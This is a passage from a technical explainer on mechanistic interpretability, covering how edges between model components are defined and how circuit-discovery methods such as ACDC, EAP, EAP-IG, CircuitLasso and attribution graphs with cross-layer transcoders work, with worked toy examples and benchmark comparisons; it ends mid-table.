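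Testing every edge this way takes a lot of compute, so search algorithms often use gradients to estimate the effect. Another option is to patch only vertices and infer the edges. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026), in *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, did this with 120 vertices in GPT-2 small, each standing for the residual stream at one layer and token. They altered a prompt to break a behaviour, restored one vertex u to its value on the intact prompt, and recorded the effect E_u on the score of the correct answer. The edge that takes the least compute is the correlation between E_u and E_v across prompts. A second kind of edge, the partial correlation, removes the part that other vertices can account for. If P is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the effects, the partial correlation is −P_uv / √(P_uu P_vv).

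For their third kind of edge, they restore two vertices together and average E_uv − E_u, which they interpret as the extent to which v carries the effect of u. The small network gives reason to doubt this interpretation. Suppose the intact input is (1, 0), the broken input is (0, 0), and the score is y1. Restoring x1 already restores h1, so restoring h1 as well adds nothing, and the edge x1 → h1 is 0. Restoring x2 changes nothing, because x2 is 0 on both inputs, but restoring h1 as well raises y1 by 1. The edge x2 → h1 is therefore 1, although x2 contributes nothing to the increase. An edge computed from two vertex patches can thus mostly reflect the importance of the second vertex.

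Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri also tested, on held-out prompts, whether patching one vertex influenced the activation of another. The average influence was 0.373 for edges ranked high by correlation, 0.305 for edges ranked high by partial correlation and 0.122 for random edges. Correlation is therefore useful for shortlisting edges to test. Their measures of whether one vertex carries another's effect varied more, so correlation doesn't replace the tests.

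### Rescaling changes the weights but not the function

Weight edges have the further problem in ReLU networks that the weights can change without changing the network's function. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) describes one such change, which multiplies a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by α and divides its outgoing weights by α. The two factors cancel because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) for any positive α.

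With α = 10, the incoming weights of h2 in the small network change from 0.1 and 1 to 1 and 10, and its outgoing weights change from 0.1 and 1 to 0.01 and 0.1. On the input (1, 0), h2 now has an activation of 1 instead of 0.1, but it still adds 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 to y2. The network's outputs stay the same for every input. However, the crossing connection x1 → h2 now has the same weight as the straight connection x1 → h1, so the two parallel channels are much harder to see in the weight graph.

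The attributions to the outputs don't change. For x1 → h2, the weight is ten times as large and the gradient from h2 to y2 is a tenth as large, so the product is still 0.1. Correlations and the effects of ablation on the outputs also stay the same. But without the gradient, the contribution to h2's incoming sum grows tenfold, because h2 is now on a larger scale.

*A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) shows how much rescaling can affect pruning by weight size. A ResNet-18 was trained on ImageNet, its channels were rescaled by factors chosen at random from 1, 128 and 4,096, the smallest weights were removed, and the remaining weights were retrained from an early checkpoint. With 80% of the weights removed, the final accuracy was 15.8%, compared with 66.5% without the rescaling, although the two networks computed the same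 function before pruning. The factors were deliberately extreme, and the 66.5% figure suggests that weight size is a usable guide to which weights matter in a network that has not been artificially rescaled.

Another score from the same work uses only weights, and rescaling does not change it. It multiplies the absolute weights along each path through an edge, then adds up the products. In the small network, two paths go through h2 → y2, so that edge's score is 0.1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1.1. After the rescaling it is 1 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.1, which is again 1.1. Pruning by this score gave 66.0% accuracy at the 80% level, with or without the random factors.

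Another remedy is to fix the scale by convention. When Filan and colleagues trained networks to form clusters, they rescaled every hidden neuron after each training step so that its incoming weights and bias had a norm of √2. Otherwise training could have improved the clustering score (the n-cut) just by rescaling neurons.

A convention about scale doesn't remove all the ambiguity. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists other changes that preserve the function, some of which also affect attributions. Duplicating h2 and halving the outgoing weights of both copies splits its attribution of 0.1 to y2 into two edges of 0.05. Adding a neuron with large incoming weights and no outgoing ones creates strong edges that have no effect on the output. If x1 always equals x2 in the data, shifting weight from x1 → h1 to x2 → h1 shifts the attributions from the inputs without changing the network's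 outputs on that data.

### Virtual weights

The virtual weight between two neurons in different layers of a transformer is the dot product d · e, where d is the earlier neuron's output vector and e is the later neuron's input vector. In the cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues, a feature writes a separate vector d into each of several layers, so its virtual weight to a later feature with input vector e is (Σd) · e, summed over the layers in between.

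*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) expresses the attribution between two transcoder features at the same token as the source feature's activation times the fixed virtual weight between them. Only the activation depends on the prompt, so a graph of virtual weights could describe a model across all prompts. It would still omit influence between tokens, because that also depends on the attention pattern.

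### Interference weights

Superposition makes virtual weights hard to read. In the earlier example of three concepts in two neurons, each concept has a virtual weight of 1 to itself and −0.5 to each of the others. The layer only needs to copy each concept. The six connections of −0.5 exist because three directions can't all be at right angles in two dimensions. If the concepts never occur together, these connections have no effect after the ReLU, but in the graph they look like mutual inhibition.

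*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) considers two definitions of interference in networks of this kind. One compares each virtual weight with the weight an ideal, uncompressed network would have. The other depends on whether ablating the weight increases the loss. In a harder version of the toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the useful and interfering weights overlap in size, so a size threshold doesn't separate them. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learned a ranking of the 16,384 virtual weights in a similar model. Keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping them all, so some of the discarded weights were increasing the loss.

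Turner and colleagues also found that large weights can be misleading in a one-layer language model. The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN", but the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any output points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights correctly promoted pieces of Chinese characters, but across the model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Writing out all the virtual weights also expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million.

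Turner and colleagues then ranked the weights by how much each one changed the model's predictions on real text. Removing the bottom 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a final training loss of about 3.3. Removing the bottom 85% raised it by just under 0.1. But nearly half of a random sample of weights were helpful on average, so even a perfect filter might leave tens of millions of edges for a one-layer model. Turner and colleagues suspect that better vertices would help more than a better filter.

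Measuring each weight's effect on the loss takes too much compute for large models, so Ameisen and colleagues use a less demanding correction based on which features are active together. For a source i and target j with virtual weight V, the corrected weight is V × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ], where E means the average over many prompts. In their example, this ranked unrelated connections lower and left more interpretable ones at the top. It also gave some tiny virtual weights high scores because the two features often occur together. The correction can miss inhibition. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so the corrected weight is zero.

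Correcting for interference this way makes the graph depend on data. Golimblevskaia and colleagues stay closer to the weights by keeping only connections far larger than the rest. Even these don't always hold in context, so they then run the model to check that the tokens predicted from these connections activate the feature.

Olah and colleagues say their team turned to attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference. On a single prompt most features are inactive, and an inactive source has an attribution of zero however large its virtual weights are. Interference from active sources can remain. For example, when the model processes "IN" in ACETYLCHOLINE, the connection to "utions" still pushes towards the wrong ending, and the other contributions have to outweigh it.

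## Finding the subgraph behind one behaviour

GPT-2 small has more than 32,000 edges between its attention heads and MLPs, and most of them contribute little to any one behaviour. Circuit discovery is the search for the few that matter. Researchers usually pick a narrow, clearly defined behaviour, because a circuit for a vague one would mix several mechanisms.

### Setting up the search

The search requires choosing a task, pairs of contrasting inputs, a score and a granularity. In Greater-Than, the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", Conmy and colleagues pair each prompt with a sentence whose starting year ends in 01, which removes the reason to avoid low numbers. The score is the total probability of endings above 17 minus the total probability of the other endings. The graph's vertices are attention heads, split into queries, keys and values, and MLP blocks.

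Another common task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) replaces the second "John" with a third name, which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", where a logit is the model's raw output for a token before it computes probabilities.

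The contrasting input partly determines which circuit the search finds. Both IOI prompts call for a name, so components that only detect this need behave the same way on both and are left out of the circuit. Good pairs are easy to write for template sentences, but *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that they are much harder to write for natural text or for behaviour that takes several steps. A single pair gives a circuit for only one prompt, so researchers average the scores over many pairs to get a circuit for a whole task, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains.

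The KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), is one score that works for any task. Here p is the full model's probability for each possible next token, and q is the circuit's. The score is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it can be computed without specifying a correct answer. However, it doesn't show whether a change makes the correct answer more or less likely.

To test a candidate circuit, researchers patch every edge outside it with activations from the contrasting prompt. In the notation of Hanna and colleagues, the input to vertex v is the sum, over all edges e from a vertex u to v, of

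iₑ z_u + (1 − iₑ) z′_u

Here iₑ is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't, z_u is the output of u in the current run, and z′_u is its output on the contrasting prompt. If m is the resulting score, and b and b′ are the full model's scores on the original and contrasting prompts, the circuit's faithfulness is (m − b′) / (b − b′).

For example, in the small two-neuron network, let the original input be (1, 0), the contrasting input be (0, 1), and the score be y1 − y2.

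| Edges in the circuit | y1 | y2 | Score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 1.01 | −0.81 | 0 |
| x1 → h1 → y1 | 1.2 | 1.01 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| The four straight edges | 1.2 | 0.01 | 1.19 | 1.23 |
| All eight edges | 1.01 | 0.2 | 0.81 | 1 |

The four straight edges score higher than the whole network. On (1, 0), the crossing edges mainly add to y2, which works against the behaviour. When they carry activations from (0, 1) instead, they mainly add to y1. A faithfulness above 1 is therefore a sign that something is missing from the circuit.

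### ACDC: testing edges one at a time

Researchers first did this search by hand. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated it with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which works backwards from the output:

1. Run the model on the contrasting prompts and save all the activations.
2. Start at the output vertex. Take one of its incoming edges and replace what the edge carries with the saved activation.
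3. Measure how much this raises the KL divergence between the full model and the remaining subgraph. If the rise is below a threshold τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise, put it back.
4. Repeat this for the vertex's other incoming edges, then for each earlier vertex in turn.

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. Deletions are permanent, so each test runs on a graph that earlier tests have pruned.

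On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 belong to the circuit that other researchers had already worked out by hand, and they cover all five of its component types. However, they make up only about a quarter of that circuit, which has 262 edges in the version that Conmy and colleagues used for comparison.

That result came from one threshold and one score. To judge ACDC across many thresholds, Conmy and colleagues used the AUC, which measures how well a method separates circuit edges from the rest. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing would give 0.5. On Greater-Than, ACDC's AUC was 0.853 with KL divergence as the score but 0.461 with the difference in probability, the score used in the run that produced the 68-edge circuit. The replacement activations also mattered. On a tiny transformer built to reverse lists, ACDC's AUC was 0.2 with activations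 from contrasting inputs and 1 with zeros. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that the choice of replacement activations may change which circuit a search recovers for the same model and task.

On IOI, ACDC kept nine attention heads, all among the 26 in the handmade circuit. It missed the "negative" heads, which lower the score of the correct name. It found them only at a much lower threshold, in a circuit of 443 edges that also included heads absent from the handmade circuit. The order of the tests can also matter. On a task where the model has to continue a repeated sequence, Conmy and colleagues got better results by testing each layer's heads in increasing order of index, even though the indices are arbitrary labels.

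ACDC needs about one forward pass, or run of the model from input to output, per edge for every prompt. For GPT-2 small, 100 prompts require more than three million prompt evaluations, though a graphics processor handles many prompts at once. The nine-head IOI search took eight minutes on an Nvidia A100, using a coarser graph that didn't separate queries, keys and values. Some searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges took several hours. Larger models have more edges, and each pass also takes longer.

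### Estimating every edge from a gradient

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate tests with an estimate called edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from u to v, the estimated change in the score L is

(z′_u − z_u) · ∂L/∂v

where ∂L/∂v is the gradient of the score with respect to the input of v. Two forward passes, one on each prompt, provide the activations. One backward pass, which computes gradients from the output back to the input, provides ∂L/∂v for every vertex at once. Each edge then needs only a dot product, and EAP keeps the edges with the largest absolute estimates.

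Syed and colleagues say the number of passes ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of vertices. This is an overstatement, because ACDC tests each edge once and the number of edges grows at most quadratically. Their method still needs only three passes, compared with about 32,000 for ACDC.

EAP matched circuits found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, even though it only approximates the effects that ACDC measures. In a small model that completes Python documentation, EAP's estimates explained 27% of the variation in the exact effects and were roughly twice as large. EAP uses a gradient, which extrapolates the effect on the score at its initial rate. But when Syed and colleagues gradually moved an edge's activation towards its contrasting value, the effect levelled off. Running ACDC on only the edges that EAP had kept gave better results than EAP alone.

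EAP can also make the opposite error, giving an important edge a value near zero, when the score is flat at the original activation but changes further away. KL divergence is the extreme case. It is at its minimum when nothing has been altered, so every gradient is zero and EAP can't use it.

Hanna and colleagues addressed this with integrated gradients, in a method called EAP-IG. They blend the token vectors of the two prompts in m steps and average the gradient over the blends:

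(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂v, measured at blend k/m

With m = 5, this takes about five times as long as EAP. Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small, aiming for circuits that contained 1–2% of the edges and recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. EAP and EAP-IG differed most on subject-verb agreement. EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the edge from the input to the first MLP too low, while EAP-IG ranked it highly. On IOI, however, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 with logit difference as the metric, while circuits based on exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

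EAP circuits can be unfaithful even though they share most of their heads and MLPs with circuits from exact tests. Hanna and colleagues therefore advise against using overlap as a substitute for faithfulness. They also ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. The circuit for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other gems") had a faithfulness of 0.61 on matching capitals to countries, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. The overlap between two circuits is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference.

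Other variants change the gradient. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes relevance patching, which uses a signal that conserves total attribution from layer to layer and needs one backward pass. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) keeps the EAP formula but modifies the backward pass.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced the main error in the gradient estimate to the term ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in a component's activation and H contains the second derivatives of the score. This term measures how sharply the score curves in the direction of the change. Earlier corrections accounted for the curvature of the component itself, but the curvature of the whole network after it was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

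Zhang and Wang divide the size of this term by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. They then correct only the components that the score marks as doubtful, using one extra backward pass for each. For large changes, they split the correction into several steps. On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. Integrated gradients would have needed about 25 days of processor time per task for models of that size.

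### Two inputs that can stand in for each other

A more accurate estimate of each edge's effect doesn't help when two edges do the same job. Conmy and colleagues illustrate this with an OR gate, 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), whose output is 1 if either input is 1.

| x | y | 1 − x − y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the output is x OR y, both inputs are 1, and removing an input sets it to 0. Removing either input alone leaves the output at 1. If ACDC tests x first, it therefore deletes x. Removing y would then lower the output to 0, so ACDC keeps y. If it tests y first, it keeps x instead. Either way, the circuit contains only one of the two inputs.

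EAP misses both inputs because it treats them separately. At x = y = 1 the ReLU receives −1, where its output is flat, so both gradients are zero. The second derivatives are also zero, so Zhang and Wang's correction adds nothing. The estimate of zero is correct for each input alone, since removing just one has no effect.

EAP-IG can find both inputs because blending the prompts changes them together. Suppose x and y both rise steadily from 0 on the contrasting prompt to 1 on the original, over five steps. At the first two steps, where both inputs are 0.2 and then 0.4, the ReLU is active and both gradients are 1. At the last three, both gradients are zero. Each input's average gradient is therefore 0.4, which gives it a clearly non-zero estimate. The method fails if x + y already exceeds 1 at the first step.

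Another solution is to search in the opposite direction, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) do in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They start from the contrasting prompt and restore one original activation at a time. For the OR gate, restoring either input raises the output from 0 to 1, so the search detects both. But an AND gate such as ReLU(x + y − 1) needs both inputs, so restoring just one has no effect, whereas removing either one from the original run has a clear effect.

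Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches and compare the results. They label an edge as part of an OR gate if only restoration finds it, part of an AND gate if only removal finds it, and additive if both do. The labels are reliable only when the two circuits are about the same size, since a larger circuit contains extra edges unrelated to gates.

They tested the idea on GPT-2 small with ACDC, EAP and a learned mask. In a learned mask, each edge has a number, and these numbers are trained to preserve the model's output while pushing as many of them as possible to zero. Deleting a circuit found by the combined search damaged the model's performance more than deleting one of equal size found by removal alone, so the combined search had found more of the mechanism. In the IOI circuit, nearly all the inputs to each OR gate came from heads with the same function, as one would expect of backups.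 But the combined circuits were no more faithful when run on their own, so the usual faithfulness test wouldn't reveal that a circuit was missing backups.

Testing every combination of edges would also find them, but the number of combinations doubles with each added edge, and finding the best circuit is provably intractable in general.

### CircuitLasso: inferring edges by regression

All the methods so far measure or estimate what happens when an activation changes. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, do without such changes. Their method, CircuitLasso, records the activations of N components on M inputs in a table X and looks for a matrix A that minimises

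‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁

The first term is the error from predicting each component's activation as a weighted sum of earlier components' activations. The second is λ times the sum of the absolute values in A, which pushes weak connections to zero. A non-zero entry Aᵢⱼ becomes an edge from i to j. The graph can't contain cycles because components can be predicted only from earlier ones.

If the components are L vectors of d numbers each, Yin and colleagues estimate that the calculation takes of order ML(L − 1)d² / (2√ε) operations, where ε is how far from the best solution it may stop. They derive conditions under which this is less than the extra computation EAP-IG needs. For prompts that are short compared with the model's width, the number of tokens must exceed L(L − 1) / (24S(2 + f)√ε), where S is the number of layers and f is the width of an MLP's hidden layer divided by the model's width.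 Taking one attention output and one MLP output from each layer of GPT-2 small gives L = 24, S = 12 and f = 4. With ε = 0.0001, CircuitLasso needs less computation for prompts longer than about 32 tokens. This comparison counts only two forward passes and one backward pass for EAP-IG, so it understates CircuitLasso's advantage over the five-step version.

| Method | Approximate passes through the model | Other work |
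|---|---|---|
| ACDC | One forward per edge (about 32,000 in GPT-2 small) | Little |
| EAP | Two forward, one backward | One dot product per edge |
| EAP-IG, five steps | Five forward, five backward | One dot product per edge |
| CircuitLasso | One forward | A regression over all the components |

One version of EAP-IG blends activations separately at every layer, so it repeats the five steps for each layer. For GPT-2 small, this takes about 60 forward and 60 backward passes per prompt or pair of prompts.

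Regression handles the OR gate better than removal does if the inputs vary enough. If all four combinations of x and y are equally common, both inputs get the same non-zero weight. But if x always equals y, the regression can't separate their effects, and if both are always 1, there is no variation to learn from.

The penalty on large weights also makes the result depend on the scale of the activations. In the small network with positive inputs, y1 is exactly h1 + 0.1 h2, and the regression finds these two edges as λ approaches zero. If h1 is shrunk tenfold and its outgoing weights are multiplied by ten, the weight on h1 would have to be 10. The regression instead selects 0.99 x1 + 0.2 h2, which is just as accurate and has smaller weights. This drops the real edge from h1 and adds a nonexistent one from x1 to y1. Putting all activations on a common scale first would avoid this particular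 error.

Yin and colleagues present the edges as a map of dependencies, not as measured causal effects. In GPT-2 small, one edge linked a feature for hunger and thirst to a feature for words ending in "-self". They call this link spurious and suspect that the two concepts often occurred in the same sentences.

The low compute requirement is most useful for graphs of features, which have an enormous number of possible edges. Yin and colleagues used a single-layer version to find features that led a classifier to guess people's professions from their gender. This took 107 seconds with Gemma-2-9B, compared with 908 seconds for an intervention-based method, and removing the features gave slightly better accuracy.

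### How well the methods recover known circuits

Circuits identified by hand are an imperfect standard for checking circuit-finding methods because the people who identified them may have missed edges or included unnecessary ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained 86 small transformers to contain circuits they had chosen in advance. During training, they swapped activations between inputs. Swapping a circuit component's activation had to change the output as the planned program required, and swapping any other component's activation had to leave the output unchanged.

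On the 16 main models, ACDC had a significantly higher AUC than EAP and learned masks, but did not differ significantly from EAP-IG. This reverses the result on handmade circuits, where EAP ranked above ACDC. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models, which could explain why EAP did badly. The gradients may be small because they trained the models until the swaps worked perfectly. The planted answers are also imperfect, because setting some components outside the circuits to zero still changed the outputs, although replacing them with averages didn't. Each model also runs only one short algorithm, so success here may not carry over to a language model.

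Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on the same 16 models and a planted IOI circuit. They counted how many edges they would have to add or delete to turn each method's circuit into the planted one.

| Method | Average number of wrong edges | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 seconds |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 seconds |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 seconds |

CircuitLasso was three times as fast as EAP-IG and about as accurate. Missing edges made up 81% of its errors. A non-linear version reduced the average to 2.84 wrong edges but lost the speed advantage, because it took 3.7 times as long as the linear one.

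Nobody knows the true circuits in ordinary language models, so *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. One score is the area under the resulting curve, which rewards circuits that perform the task well. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which also penalises circuits that outperform the model, as the four straight edges did in the small network. The next table gives the second score for three combinations of task and model, along with the AUC on a planted IOI circuit. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions.

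| Method | Planted IOI circuit (higher is better) | IOI, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) | ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1 8B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not run |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
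| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Not run |

Mueller and colleagues judge EAP-IG with blended inputs the best method overall, but the results in the table depend heavily on the task. The methods are nearly tied on GPT-2 small, the model researchers have studied most. On ARC-Challenge, plain EAP did best, and blending activations gave a score twice as far from the ideal as plain EAP's.

Exact patching ranked first on GPT-2 small but did worse than randomly chosen edges on the planted circuit. It was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, which may partly explain the poor result. They also point out that it measures each edge separately, so even exact measurements can fail to predict the effect of removing many edges together. The learned mask accounts for many edges at once, but it wasn't the best method either. On Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, exact patching was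 too slow to run and the learned mask needed too much memory.

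## Attribution graphs: tracing one output through learned features

An attribution graph covers one output on one prompt, mostly in terms of learned features, unlike the circuits in the searches above. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in March 2025. They first train a transcoder, which they can reuse for every prompt. For each prompt, they rewrite the model's computation in terms of the transcoder's features, calculate the edges and prune the graph. They tried this on an 18-layer research model and on the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

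### Training a cross-layer transcoder

An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP layer. A cross-layer transcoder imitates all of them together. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x(ℓ) is a token's vector at layer ℓ, the feature activations at that layer are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

The encoder matrix E(ℓ) has one row for each feature. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

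ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Each column of the decoder matrix D(k→ℓ) is the vector that one feature from layer k adds to the estimate. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ)

The first sum runs over the layers and measures how far the estimates are from the real MLP outputs y(ℓ). The second sum runs over all the features, where dᵢ is feature i's decoder vectors joined into one vector, and λ and c are constants the researchers choose. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the second sum roughly counts the active features. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could reduce this penalty without changing the estimates, by shrinking every activation and enlarging every decoder vector by the same factor.

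A penalty controls the number of active features only indirectly. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets that number directly. For each token in the language model Qwen3-8B, its transcoder keeps the 360 strongest features across all 36 layers. The division among layers is learned during training. The hardest middle layer received about 14 features, and the last layer received fewer than one on average.

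### Building an exact copy for one prompt

The replacement model runs like the original, except that the transcoder's estimates replace the MLP outputs. Errors build up across layers because earlier errors alter the residual stream that later layers read, and the transcoder was not trained on such altered streams. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in about 50% of cases. The test included only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy completions did not inflate the figure.

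Because a model that disagrees with the original half the time can't reliably explain a particular output, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. This local model differs from the general one in two ways.

The first is an error term at every layer and token, y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ), which is the real MLP output minus the transcoder's estimate. If the output is (3, 1) and the estimate is (2.7, 1.2), the error term is (0.3, −0.2). It then stays constant, like another input.

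The second is that attention patterns and normalisation stay fixed at their values from the original run. (Normalisation divides a token's vector by a measure of its size before a layer reads it.) An attention head's output, AXW_VW_O, is linear in X once the pattern A is fixed. The only remaining non-linear steps are the features' thresholds. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, notes that freezing these parts makes the direct effect of one vertex on another exact.

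The local replacement model reproduces all the original model's outputs on its own prompt because the error terms supply whatever the transcoder misses, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. Even a transcoder that always output zero would give a perfect match, so the match doesn't show that the transcoder is accurate. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) sets a harder standard, under which a replacement model should explain the behaviour on its own and react to changes as the original does.

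### Vertices and edges

The graph has four kinds of vertex:

- the embedding of each token in the prompt, which is the vector the model starts from
- each active feature, with a separate vertex for every token on which it is active
- an error vertex for each layer and token
- the most likely output tokens

The weight of an edge is again the source's activation times the strength of the connection. For a source feature s and a target feature t, Ameisen and colleagues calculate

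a_s × Σ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ→t) e_t

Here d_s(ℓ) is the vector that s writes at layer ℓ, e_t is the vector t uses to read the residual stream, and the sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target. The matrix J is the sum over all routes through attention heads and the residual stream. A step along the stream leaves the vector unchanged, while a step through a head multiplies it by W_VW_O and by the attention weight between the two tokens.

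Suppose a feature on the word "Digital" has an activation of 2, and one head carries its output to the last token with an attention weight of 0.5. If the head turns the feature's vector into one whose dot product with e_t is 3, the edge weight is 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. With an attention weight of 0.1, the edge weight would be 0.6.

A feature is active when the sum of its incoming edges exceeds a threshold. This rules out some one-step computations. If a feature receives one contribution from each number in an addition problem and is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because those two problems contain the same four contributions. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 includes an intermediate feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. This feature feeds into features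 for sums ending in 5, while a parallel path estimates how large the sum is.

### How the 18-layer model completes an acronym

Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The main paths in its attribution graph start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that promote its initial in the right position. For example, "Analytics" activates features that Ameisen and colleagues label "say _A", where the underscore stands for any letter. Both "Digital" and "Analytics" contribute to "say DA_". These features in turn contribute to "say DAG" and to the output itself. Other features indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym and already includes the N.

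Each word also has a direct edge to the output, which passes through attention heads without involving another feature. The word "National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by affecting where the heads attend, which the graph doesn't explain.

These labels belong to groups of features that the researchers assembled by hand. For example, three features are active on "Digital" and respond to the word in different contexts and with different capitalisation. For this prompt, it only matters that the word starts with D, so the researchers merged the three into one "supernode". They tried automatic clustering, but no single method produced all the groupings they needed. The readable diagram therefore depends on human judgement as well as on the calculated edges.

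### Measuring influence

Haiku's largest transcoder has an average of 235 active features per token, so a 20-token prompt has about 4,700. A feature can influence only features in later layers, at the same or later tokens, which still leaves roughly five million possible edges.

To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues need to know how much each vertex matters through all its paths to the output. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total arriving at its target, so that the edges into each vertex add up to 1. Let A be the matrix of these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The entries of A² give the total strength of all two-step paths, those of A³ cover three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix is the sum

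B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix.

Take a graph with just a token, a feature and an output. The output takes 0.6 of its input from the feature and 0.4 from the token, and the feature takes all of its input from the token. In that order, the matrices are:

| Target | A: from token | A: from feature | B: from token | B: from feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
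| Feature | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Output | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The column for the output as a source is all zeros. The only two-step path runs from the token through the feature to the output, and its strength is 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. No path has more than two steps, so B = A + A². The token's total influence on the output is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, and the feature's is 0.6. These totals add up to more than 1 because the influence that passes through the feature counts toward both.

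Now suppose the feature takes only 0.7 of its input from the token and 0.3 from an error vertex. The token's influence falls to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82, and the error vertex has the remaining 0.18. The graph's replacement score is therefore 0.82, the fraction of influence on the output that starts at the prompt rather than at an error. The completeness score, a more lenient measure, averages the share of each vertex's direct inputs that don't come from errors, giving more weight to influential vertices.

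The matrix discards signs, as a graph of absolute weights does. If a feature receives +3 from one source and −2 from another, its net input is 1, but the matrix records shares of 0.6 and 0.4. Influence therefore measures how much a vertex takes part in the computation, and a vertex with high influence may be suppressing the output.

### Pruning

Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph in two steps. They first rank the vertices by their influence on the output and keep the highest-ranked ones until these account for about 80% of the total. They then recalculate the influences in the smaller graph and score each edge by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's influence. In the original three-vertex example, the edge from token to feature scores 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, the edge from feature to output also scores 0.6, and the direct edge from token to output scores 0.4. They keep the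 highest-scoring edges until these account for about 98% of the total. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses 80% for features and 95% for edges.

The default thresholds typically keep only one edge in 500. The next table gives the results for another acronym at four vertex thresholds. The pruned vertices count as errors in the completeness score.

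| Influence kept | Vertices | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
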